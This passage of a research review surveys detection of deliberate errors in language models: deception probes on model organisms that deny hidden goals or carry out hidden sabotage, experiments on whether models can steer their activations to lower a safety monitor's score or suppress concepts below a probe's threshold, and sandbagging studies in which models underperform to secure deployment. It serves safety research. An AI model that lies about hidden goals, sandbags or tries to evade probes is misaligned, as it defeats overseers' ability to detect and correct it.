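Cooney and colleagues used small training sets and simple classifiers, so stronger probes might do better on the same organisms. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 163,016 labelled conversations. In most, the assistant answers a question and then says whether its answer was accurate. The conversation or common knowledge shows whether the assistant's last statement is false, so nobody has to establish what a particular model believes.

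Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many words. To judge an answer, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's reply as "Yes" or "No". They subtract the probe's score for one reply from its score for the other, which removes anything in the conversation that affects both scores equally.

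The falsehoods in their main tests came from four different sources:

| Source of the falsehood | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Agents carry out a hidden task alongside the user's | Up to 0.987 |
| Hint in the prompt | The model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question | Near 1 for all but the smaller models |
| Developer's own training | Chinese models answer politically sensitive questions | At least 0.98, except for the smallest model |
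| Training by researchers | Eight organisms deny a hidden goal | 0.63 to 0.997 |

The agents in the sabotage test were instructed to carry out the hidden task, so the result does not show that probes would catch an agent that chose sabotage for its own reasons. But the probes did more than detect the instruction, because the test counted the agent's steps before the sabotage as innocent. The probes slightly outperformed the best language model that judged the agents by their actions alone, which had an AUROC of 0.977, and cost far less to run.

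The hint test comes closest to a deliberate error on a factual question. The researchers chose questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to give a different answer. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the conversation showed whether the hint had changed the answer. But a model that follows a hint may have changed its mind instead of lying. In the follow-up question, the researchers asked whether it would have given the same answer without help, so the probe may have detected the hint's influence and not a belief that the answer was false.

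The political falsehoods are valuable because nobody created them to test a probe. The probes detected them even though the conversation did not reveal that the model knew they were false. However, another language model decided which answers were false. Answers that repeat an official position may also be worded differently from frank ones, and a probe could use that difference.

#### The organisms that Cooney's detectors missed

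Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, so the results are fairly directly comparable. The new probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on five of the eight and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms. Better training data and more flexible probes therefore detect much of what the earlier detectors missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a judge could recognize from the model's reasoning, which may have made the test easier.

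The model's output probabilities did just as well. After the follow-up question, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial. This gave a median AUROC of 0.913 across the organisms, compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe. A model can therefore deny a hidden goal while its probabilities still distinguish the false denial from a true one. For these organisms, reading the activations added little to asking the follow-up question and comparing the probabilities.

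The probes did worst on the organism that underperforms in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not believe it has this habit when asked, in which case its denial is not a lie. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example also supplies evidence in the text that the denial is false. The probes had been trained on falsehoods of that kind, so the improvement does not prove that the model's belief changed.

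Another organism shows how a model's belief may depend on the situation. Its training led it to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers while flagging 2% of honest ones. When the organism gave the same denial to free users, the probe caught 2%. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one without the promotional goal. An overseer who probes a model in one setting may therefore miss deception that would occur in another.

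These tests mostly involved denials of a hidden behaviour, not the wrong answers that the behaviour produces. An overseer checking mathematics needs to know whether a particular solution contains a deliberate mistake. Detecting the denials does not show that a probe can detect such mistakes.

### Lies that a model is told to conceal

A signal that appears in deliberate errors and not in honest ones would avoid much of the ambiguity in confidence probes. Nyoma (2026) claims in *Rift* to have found one, reasoning that a lying model has to process both the truth and the lie, so its activations should be more complex.

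To measure this, Nyoma arranges the activations for a text in a table with one row per token (a word or word fragment). The table can be broken down into independent patterns, each with a strength s. The measure is the share of the total strength that remains after removing the eight strongest patterns:

R = 1 − (s₁ + … + s₈)/(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

Nyoma compared two GPT-2 models. One gave right answers normally and wrong ones after a trigger word, while the other had learned only the wrong answers. Both gave the same falsehoods, but R averaged 0.165 for the model that had also learned the right answers and 0.077 for the other. In three newer models of up to 7 billion parameters, R was in every case higher for an instructed lie than for an honest answer to the same question.

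Nyoma also told two of these models to mislead the user in a bluffing game and let them invent their own lies. R still separated the lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 1.0 when Nyoma added an instruction to make the lie sound natural.

The GPT-2 comparison has a serious weakness, because some or all of the difference in R could come from a trigger word in the prompts and not from lying. Only the prompts for deliberate lies contained this word, which made them longer and different in content. R depends on the length of the text, and is zero for any text of eight tokens or fewer. Without the trigger, the model that knew the truth scored 0.076, almost the same as the model that had learned only falsehoods. In a separate test on one Qwen model, Nyoma matched the lengths of honest and deceptive prompts and R still identified every lie, but those lies came from instructions to play a role.

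R also rose when the smallest of the newer models made something up without intending to deceive. Distinguishing that model's lies from its honest errors required comparing its answer with an honest answer to the same question. Lies and honest errors were easier to separate in the larger models, but an overseer who doesn't know whether an answer is honest will seldom have an honest one to compare it with.

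The concealment result covers only models that were told to sound convincing to a user, which is a request about their words. The instruction did not explain how the detector worked or give the models feedback from it. A model can fully follow the instruction without trying to change its activations. Nyoma leaves open whether training against the detector could teach a model to lower R while still lying.

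## Whether a model can control the activations a probe reads

A model controls what it writes, so a probe helps an overseer only if the model does not also control the activations the probe reads. A model that could control them might make its activations during a false answer look like those behind a true one.

People can learn something similar through neurofeedback, in which a computer measures a person's brain activity, turns it into a score and shows them the score as it changes. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen. The circle grows when their brain activity matches a particular pattern. They aren't told how its size is calculated, so they learn to produce the pattern by trial and error. In other experiments, people and animals have learned to control single neurons, usually over hours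 or days of practice.

### Choosing words and changing activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback for language models. They recorded a model's activations on short sentences describing moral and immoral acts, then measured how far the activations pointed in a chosen direction, such as the one a morality probe uses. They labelled sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0. The model saw up to 256 labelled sentences and had to imitate one of the labels. The researchers told it that the labels reflected its internal activity, but not what they measured.

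In the explicit version of the task, the model writes a new sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers put a randomly chosen sentence in the model's reply, and the model has to shift its activations as it processes that sentence.

Only implicit control, in which the sentence is fixed, tests whether a model can change its internal states. A model that chooses its own sentence and notices that label 1 goes with kind acts can write about a kind act, and its activations will change because the words are different. They would change in much the same way if someone else wrote that sentence for it. When the sentence is fixed, the activations on each word can still change because they also depend on everything earlier in the conversation, including the instruction.

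Ji-An and colleagues measured control with Cohen's d:

d = (average score when imitating label 1 − average score when imitating label 0) / standard deviation

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a random score from the first group is higher than a random score from the second 64% of the time.

The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models the researchers tested could perform explicit control, and they improved with more examples. Control was strongest along the morality direction, and stronger along directions in which activations vary a lot than along those in which they vary little. Implicit control was much weaker and close to zero in the early layers, although it tended to grow in deeper layers and larger models. Even explicit control was imprecise. The researchers estimated that one Llama model could selectively control between 32 and 128 of the thousands of dimensions in its activation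 space.

Explicit control could still help a model evade a probe, because a model in ordinary use can choose its wording. Ji-An and colleagues expect real evasion to resemble explicit control more than implicit control. But a model that gives a one-word verdict on a video has almost no choice of wording, so it would need implicit control to evade the probe.

### Simpler explanations

Aoki and colleagues argue that even the implicit result may not show control of internal states. Before the fixed sentence, the model reads many examples and an instruction to imitate some of them, so it may have planned a kind or unkind sentence of its own. Its activations on the fixed sentence may still partly reflect that plan. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, raises the same objection and concedes that it partly applies to his own experiments.

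Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, rechecked Ji-An and colleagues' companion claim that models can predict the labels of new sentences by monitoring their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues also shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so that its direction no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. The models had probably learned what the sentences with each label had in common, and could have used the same knowledge in the control task.

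This objection matters less to an overseer than to someone studying introspection, because if planning a kind sentence changes the probe's score on an unkind one, the probe is less reliable whatever the mechanism. But the mechanism does affect how widespread the problem would be. A model that works from the meaning of labelled examples needs to see such examples, and an overseer has no reason to show it its own probe scores.

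### Holding the sentence fixed

Aoki and colleagues tested a model without giving it labelled examples. The model repeated one sentence for 50 turns and saw a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, and the model had to maximize it without knowing what it measured. Some sessions rewarded high probe readings and others rewarded low ones, so if the model could control its activations, the readings should have been higher in the sessions that rewarded high readings.

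Four Llama and Qwen models did this only unreliably. Half of the 120 comparisons used the probe's reading, and half used the model's own judgement of the sentence. In 45 of them, the two kinds of session differed significantly in the right direction. That is far more than chance would produce, but 19 of the 45 came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and only 8 came from the 40 comparisons on truth. All the effects were small (d below 0.5).

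A larger study, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), found clearer evidence of control, though the effects were still small. It used 42 scores, most of which had no obvious connection to a sentence's meaning. On the scale used, 100 points covered nearly the whole range found in ordinary sentences.

In the first experiment, models wrote their own sentences. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts when it wrote sentences for them, so its success didn't depend on special access to its own activations. At least part of that success came from learning which sentences scored well.

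The researchers then fixed the sentence for 30 turns and tested ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each session with otherwise identical ones in which the displayed scores were random, because activations also drift as a conversation gets longer. The measure of control was

(real − random, when told to raise the score) − (real − random, when told to lower it)

For example, suppose a model told to raise the score reaches 58 with real feedback and 55 with random feedback, while a model told to lower it reaches 56 with real feedback and 55 with random feedback. Real feedback raised the score by 3 points in the first case and 1 point in the second, so the measure is the difference, 2.

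Three of the ten models showed significant control over their activations: Qwen3.5-27B (1.8 points), Qwen3.6-27B (1.1) and Gemma-4-31B (0.4). The other seven models' effects were within 0.2 points of zero. The two Qwen models showed the effect within a few turns, and explaining how the score worked made no difference to their results. This is the best evidence so far that some models can change their activations without changing their words, but an effect of one or two points would rarely move an answer's score across a probe's threshold.

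#### Trying to lower a safety monitor's score

Baldelli and colleagues also tested eight of the models against probes for six properties, including deception and falsehood. Each model repeated a sentence that the probe already flagged and tried to raise or lower the probe's score. A model would have to do something similar to hide a deliberate error.

Averaged over the six probes, no model lowered the score as instructed. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed any control, about one point, and it did so by raising the score. Models did worse when they were told what the probe detected, because those instructed to lower the score often raised it. Letting the models reason before each reply made the results noisier and produced no lasting control on average, although Qwen3.5-27B showed some against the falsehood probe when it didn't know what the score measured.

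Drift in the probes' scores was a bigger problem than the model's control over them. Scores on the same sentence shifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. An overseer who sets a threshold using short conversations could get misleading results in long ones, even from a model that isn't trying to influence the probe.

### Telling a model not to think of something

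In another set of experiments, Lindsey told Claude models up to Opus 4.1 to think about a word such as "aquariums", or not to think about it, while copying an unrelated sentence. All of the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to think about it, most still represented it somewhat more strongly than unrelated words.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. It measured how strongly each concept appeared while the model copied the sentence, and compared this with a baseline from prompts that did not mention the concept. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations of the baseline, at the layer where each effect was largest.

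| Model | Rise when told to think of the concept | Fall below normal when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 |
| GLM 5.2 744B | 7.11 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Models could usually raise a concept's activation far above its normal level, but when told not to think of the concept, they mostly only returned the activation to normal. Gemma 4 31B pushed it furthest below normal. The smallest model in the table had the best overall control of the 25 models, so size is a poor predictor of this ability.

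Most of the models could also set a concept's strength to four increasing levels on request. Kowalski and colleagues point out that a model with this control could in principle hold a signal just below a probe's threshold. Gemma 3 27B could keep a concept active while factoring polynomials without losing accuracy, though the effect was no longer clear on the hardest problems. Nobody had trained the models to do this. In two Olmo models, control improved during ordinary training.

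Returning a concept's activation to its normal level was enough to hide the concept from most probes. Probes for nine models were set to flag 1% of ordinary copies. For most of the models, they caught nearly every case where the model was thinking of the concept. When the models were told not to think of it, the probes caught only 5% to 21% of cases. Three other methods of reading activations also mostly missed the concept.

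An earlier result seems to conflict with this. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that a forbidden concept was easier to detect in a model's activations than one that the prompt never mentioned. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probe score was up to 0.63 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But that score averages over all the text, apparently including the instruction that names the concept, so the probe may have partly detected the instruction. Kowalski and colleagues, by contrast, read activations only from the words that the model wrote. When Ramnauth and Scassellati used only the last token, the difference peaked at 0.28 in an early layer and shrank in deeper ones.

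#### What the normal level is for a lie

Hiding a concept such as bread is easy when the sentence is about a crowded bus, because the model has no reason to represent bread. A model that ignored the instruction to hide it might get the same result. When a model lies, however, the lie may produce the signal that a deception probe detects. The signal's normal level would then be high enough to trigger the probe, so the model would have to push the signal below that level to avoid detection.

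This probably explains why models could hide a concept in one study but not lower a safety monitor's score in the other. Baldelli and colleagues started with sentences that the probes already flagged, so their experiment is the better guide to whether a model could hide a lie. The suppression results are more worrying for a probe that looks for a passing thought, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested, though Kowalski and colleagues tested only simple, harmless concepts.

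### Confidence, stronger models and incentives

None of these studies tested whether a model can control the direction that a confidence probe reads. Ji-An and colleagues suggest confidence judgements as a topic for future work. The closest experiment is in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), which measured how strongly two competing answers, such as Paris and New York, appeared in a model's activations while it reasoned. Two models then learned from examples to sort the strength of an answer into three levels, with 42% to 54% accuracy. Singh and colleagues got 48% to 57% from classifiers that saw only two names from each example, so the models may have relied on the text. The models also only had to report the strength, not change it.

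A confidence probe might be easier to fool than a deception probe. To get a false answer past a confidence probe, a model has to raise the probe's score, whereas a deception probe's score has to be lowered, which models did badly. Models are much better at strengthening a signal than at removing it. But thinking about certainty may not affect a probe trained on right and wrong answers, and the truth probe was the hardest of the three to control in the experiment by Aoki and colleagues.

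These studies also did not test the strongest current models. Most experiments used open models, and the fixed-sentence feedback experiments used none larger than 70 billion parameters. The newest model Lindsey tested was Claude Opus 4.1. Results from weaker models are hard to extrapolate, because control increased with model size in Ji-An and colleagues' study but did not track model size in Kowalski and colleagues' study.

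The models had little reason of their own to change their activations. Lindsey found that promising Opus 4.1 a reward for thinking about a word worked about as well as telling it to, so a direct instruction isn't necessary. But the prompt named the word and linked it to the reward. A model hiding a deliberate error would have to work out that a probe might be reading its activations and which change would hide the error, usually without seeing the probe's score.

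All of these experiments left the model's weights unchanged. Training a model against a probe is a separate and stronger threat, because it can change how the model produces the activations the probe reads.

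## How tampering and training change uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty estimate can also go wrong because someone alters the model's input or retrains the model.

### Confidence can change while answers stay the same

An image classifier gives each picture a label and a confidence score. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to photographs that left classifiers as accurate as before but more confident in their wrong labels than in their right ones. In one example, the changes made a classifier more confident when it mislabeled binoculars as a tank than when it correctly labeled an actual tank. With the largest of these tiny changes, about 20% of one classifier's most confident labels were wrong.

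Small changes to the pictures disrupted three common estimates of uncertainty: the softmax score, which is the probability a network gives its chosen label; ensembles, which average the scores of several separately trained networks; and dropout, which averages repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. Averaging did not protect ensembles or dropout. The label depends only on which side of a boundary a picture falls, while confidence depends on how far the picture is from that boundary, so a change too small to alter the label can still alter the confidence.

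Language models have the same weakness. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained four models so that a hidden trigger in the prompt made them less certain about multiple-choice questions without changing the answer they ranked first. On a question with six options, a model that gives one option a probability of 0.95 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.28 nats. If it gives the same option 0.20 and the others 0.16 each, the entropy is 1.79, almost the maximum, but the top answer hasn't changed.

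The simplest trigger worked on 97% to 100% of test questions, depending on the model. It counted as working if it raised uncertainty by any amount, so these figures don't show how large the effect was. The experiment only raised uncertainty, which could make people distrust right answers but would not help a false answer pass an uncertainty check.

Stated confidence is harder to change without also changing the answer. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) altered prompts with changes such as typos and synonyms, and lowered models' average stated confidence by up to 30%. The models often changed their answers too. Most of the defences the researchers tried either did nothing or made matters worse.

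Accuracy and uncertainty can therefore change independently, and an overseer who monitors only accuracy may not notice that a check has stopped working. But a model acting on its own has fewer options than these outside attackers, who could edit the input or retrain the model, and some of whom could measure how each change affected the score. While answering a question, a model can't retrain itself and usually doesn't see the score.

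A model making a deliberate error already knows the right answer, which is an advantage because Galil and El-Yaniv needed the right label for each picture to decide whether to raise or lower the classifier's confidence. Their attacks show that outside tampering can make confidence a poor guide to accuracy, but not that a model could do the same to its own confidence.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

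Developers can also distort a model's uncertainty by accident. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied a way to train a model on questions without known answers. The model answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer as the right one. Each response y earns

r(y) = 1 if its answer matches the majority, and 0 otherwise

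An overseer would normally take low sampling disagreement as a sign that the model knows the answer. Here it becomes the goal of training.

Suppose the model gives each possible answer a to a problem with probability p(a). Over many samples, its average reward is the probability of its most common answer, max p(a). This is highest, at 1, when the model always gives the same answer to the problem, whether or not that answer is right. A model that answered "1" to every problem would therefore get the same reward as one that solved every problem.

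For example, suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are right, 45% share one wrong answer, and the remaining 25% are spread evenly over five other wrong answers. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, so it gets a reward of 1 and the right answer gets 0. The average reward is 0.45. Training subtracts that average from each response's reward, so the shared wrong answer scores +0.55 and the right one −0.45. With true labels, the average would be 0.30 and the right answer would score +0.70.

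If each round of training doubled the odds of the winning answer, the model would change as follows:

| Rounds of training | Answers matching the majority | Right answers | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30% | 1.47 |
| 1 | 62% | 21% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 87% | 7% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 0.21 |

Semantic entropy would show the model becoming more certain while it almost stopped giving the right answer. If 45% of the answers had been right and 30% had been the same wrong answer, the same training would have raised accuracy to 96%. The reward reinforces whichever answer is already the most common, so it helps on questions where that answer is right.

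### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues saw both effects. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model, separately on three sets of problems. Each time, its peak accuracy on new problems was roughly double its starting accuracy. On two of the sets, training with the agreement reward worked about as well as training on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the agreement reward led to 75% of the final performance reached by training on true answers.

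Accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the agreement reward rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer "1". Accuracy also collapsed on an easier set when the model trained on it more than twice.

Different measures of sampling disagreement would give opposite results on the collapsed model. Its text was almost random, so entropy computed from exact wording would be high. But a check that grouped responses by their final answer would show no disagreement.

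In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a collapse that was harder to spot than the incoherent text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the same kind of reward. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All of its samples agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

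This model produced the right answer in its reasoning and then consistently gave a wrong one. An overseer who saw only the final answers couldn't distinguish it from a model using strategic consistency, but one who also read the reasoning would see the error. The training encouraged the model to give the answer that would win the vote, not to mislead anyone.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

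The worked example looks at one question, but each training step combines many. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this makes majority votes safer than the example suggests. They measured the direction in which each question moved the model's weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question itself. The rest came from the other questions, so wrong votes did serious damage only if many of them moved the weights in the same direction.

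Random errors show why. Suppose they flip each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, with probability ε. The average reward is then

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)r + ε

The added ε is the same for every response, so it disappears when training subtracts the average reward. This leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If errors flip 30% of the rewards, the expected change to the weights is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

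Errors that follow a shared rule don't cancel. Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of training updates with that of the true update using the cosine, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% based on response length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way reduced it to −0.13, which means training pushed slightly away from the right answers. For majority votes, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

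Training even corrected some majority answers on problems outside the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected from chance differences between samples. The improvement must have come from training on other questions.

These results cover only the start of training, and training on true answers still worked better than training on votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on a standard mathematics test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed came hundreds of steps later. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, or when many questions share an error. The second condition is met once a model starts answering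 "1" to everything, because its wrong votes then push the model in the same direction.

Batch size may be another reason for the different results. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step and Wilson and colleagues used 256. In Wilson and colleagues' main model, the shared signal began to outweigh the noise somewhere between 37 and 50 questions.

Deliberate errors could easily all go in the same direction. For example, a moderation model that deliberately let hateful videos through would make the same kind of error on each one. If Wilson and colleagues are right about shared errors, rewarding agreement would strengthen this bias instead of averaging it out, but they did not test deliberate errors.

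### Delaying the collapse

The simplest protection is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a labelled sample of just 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to choose a stopping point, though this still requires some known answers.

They also tried taking all the votes from the original model and keeping them fixed, which made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues are less positive. They found that fixed votes were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but produced much less of the improvement that true answers would give. Fixed votes may therefore make training safer but slower.

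Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse for three passes through the data. Developers can select these problems without knowing the answers, by choosing those on which the model's samples agree most. The agreement reward soon settled at around 0.9, so the model had little to gain from increasing it further. Shafayat and colleagues warn that collapse could still occur with longer training.

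The starting model matters too. Rahman and colleagues found that majority votes gave lasting improvements only in models specialized in mathematics. A small Llama model gained substantially from votes only after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and fine-tuning on final solutions alone was not enough. It improved most when it had also trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage excessive agreement directly. When they trained with ordinary voting, agreement among the model's answers rose much faster than it did in training on true answers and soon reached its limit, while accuracy levelled off after about 125 steps. Their method gives less weight to questions on which the model's answers are already nearly uniform. Combined with a better way of counting votes, it raised one model's average accuracy from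 51.6% to 53.3%. Training on the true answers to the same problems gave 78.7%, so the two changes together closed only a small part of the gap.

### Overconfidence from rewarding right answers

Rewarding a model for matching true answers avoids this kind of collapse, but it can still make the model overconfident. The usual reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how certain the model was. On any one question, the expected reward is the total probability the model gives to right responses. The model can therefore earn the maximum by putting all its probability on a single right response, and it gains nothing by remaining unsure.

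*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that every optimum has this form. That is too strong, because a mixture of several correct responses would earn the same reward. The reward therefore permits extreme certainty but does not require it. The danger is that the model may be just as certain on new questions that it gets wrong.

When they trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Calibration error may have fallen only because the confident model was right more often. A separate overconfidence score, which covers only the ranges where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The published formula would not allow this score to exceed the total calibration error, as it does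 here, so the researchers presumably averaged over the overconfident answers alone.

Those figures use the model's output probabilities. Its stated confidence also became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, with the average AUROC falling from 0.61 to 0.53, little better than guessing.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the model generally gave right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap between them. The narrower gap makes right and wrong responses harder to tell apart by probability, whatever threshold an overseer sets. If both had risen equally, the overseer could have compensated by raising the threshold.

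The model's entropy also fell sharply, and its responses became less varied. Repeated sampling would therefore probably show less disagreement, even on questions the model still got wrong. Less varied training data generally made entropy fall further.

#### Keeping some uncertainty

Training can make a model more accurate without reducing its entropy. Jin and colleagues added a bonus that applied whenever the model's entropy fell below its original level. The model kept improving on competition mathematics and ended up more accurate than one trained without the bonus. In a separate comparison, a small fixed bonus for entropy reduced overconfidence, while a penalty on entropy increased it.

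They also found that most of the lost entropy came from the words in responses that scored above average, because training makes those words more probable. By changing how much weight training gives these words, they could control entropy while keeping accuracy competitive.

Another fix is to reward calibrated confidence reports, as Damani and colleagues did with the Brier score. Ma and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the reward for accuracy, because making right answers more probable tends to raise confidence, while an overconfident model needs to lower it. Their method therefore trains the two parts of a response separately, rewarding the solution for being right and the confidence report at the end for matching the model's actual success.

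The measure of success combines the result of the individual answer with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the question. If three of the eight are right, the share is 0.375. The combined measure is a steadier target than a single result, which can only be 0 or 1.

The table shows averages for stated confidence over the same five benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error |
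|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Reward for right answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Brier term added to that reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards for solution and confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The Brier term reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Ma and colleagues emphasize this loss, which was larger on one benchmark (from 40.0% to 32.8%), but that benchmark has only 30 problems. Both calibration rewards removed most of the calibration error, at least for honest errors on mathematics problems.

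### Rewarding agreement with a user's mistake

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the trained model's calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 38% of the time, so the experiment does not establish that the training worsened calibration.

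The training may have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo sampled, and training barely changed its accuracy on the test questions. A standard statistical correction reduced the trained model's calibration error to 0.042, below the original model's 0.060 after the same correction. The experiment tested one small model, so stronger training or a different model might give a different result.

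### When the check becomes the target

Sahoo rewarded the model for false answers and certain-sounding language, and any change in its calibration was a side effect. Rewarding a model's internal certainty did far more damage. Besides majority votes, Rahman and colleagues tested a reward based on how strongly the model favoured some words over others as it wrote, regardless of whether its answers were right. Under this reward, performance collapsed in every setting they tried. Even the mathematics model that had remained stable under majority votes collapsed after about 200 steps.

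Agreement and confidence are useful evidence that a model knows the answer when training does not reward them, because knowing the answer is one of the main reasons a model would show them. Once training rewards them directly, the model can learn to produce them in other ways, including by giving the same answer to every question. A check can therefore stop indicating whether the model knows the answer, even when the model does not intend to deceive anyone. In these experiments, using the check itself as the training target caused this most reliably.

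Rewards for calibrated reports are safer because they compare the model's confidence with known results. Without such results, developers should not include a check in the reward if they want to rely on it later. They should also retest the check on labelled questions after each round of training, since even a reward for right answers can change how often the model is right at a given level of confidence.

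## What sandbagging experiments show about deliberate errors

Retesting a check on labelled questions works only if the model tries to answer them correctly. A sandbagging model gets some of them wrong on purpose. In most sandbagging experiments, the researchers know the right answers and what the model can do, so they can tell when it is underperforming.

### Whether models sandbag

Models have underperformed in experiments when researchers told them to, trained them to, or put them in constructed scenarios that gave them a reason to. The first two kinds of experiment show that a model can sandbag, but only the third provides evidence about whether it would choose to.

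In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues told a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model then gave wrong answers to questions it readily answered under other instructions, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues recount in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). Van der Weij and colleagues also trained models to underperform on chosen tests while keeping their general performance.

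Also in 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues instead gave a model a reason to do badly. They told it that its goal was to advance mathematical research, and that its developers would not deploy it if it got more than half of the answers right. It scored lower than it did when it wasn't told about the deployment rule, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) adapted a version of this scenario that assigns the model no goal. They prompted Mistral Large to do its best, but according to a developer's note, a model that did too well at maths would not be deployed. Mistral Large solved only 67% of 30 school-level problems, although it could solve all of them. One wrong answer included the reasoning that a correct one might jeopardize the model's deployment.

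Summerfield and colleagues doubt that such results show much about what models would do on their own. They compare the experiments to 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, in which trainers unknowingly cued the signs they hoped to see. A note about the penalty for high scores could be a similar cue, because the model may take it as a hint about what its developers want. Tice and colleagues ran a control in which the note described a penalty for low scores instead. This control shows that the note's content mattered, but a model taking hints would also respond to the content.

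Deciding which wrong answers to count is also hard. *Propensities Please* counts an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and another model, after reading the reasoning, judges that the error was deliberate. This excludes honest mistakes, but also any deliberate error whose motive never appears in the reasoning. The scenario's system prompt also tells the model to underperform covertly, so the sandbagging is closer to following an instruction than to a free choice.

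### Test awareness in current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling their written reasoning and completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the monitoring result a little less reassuring.

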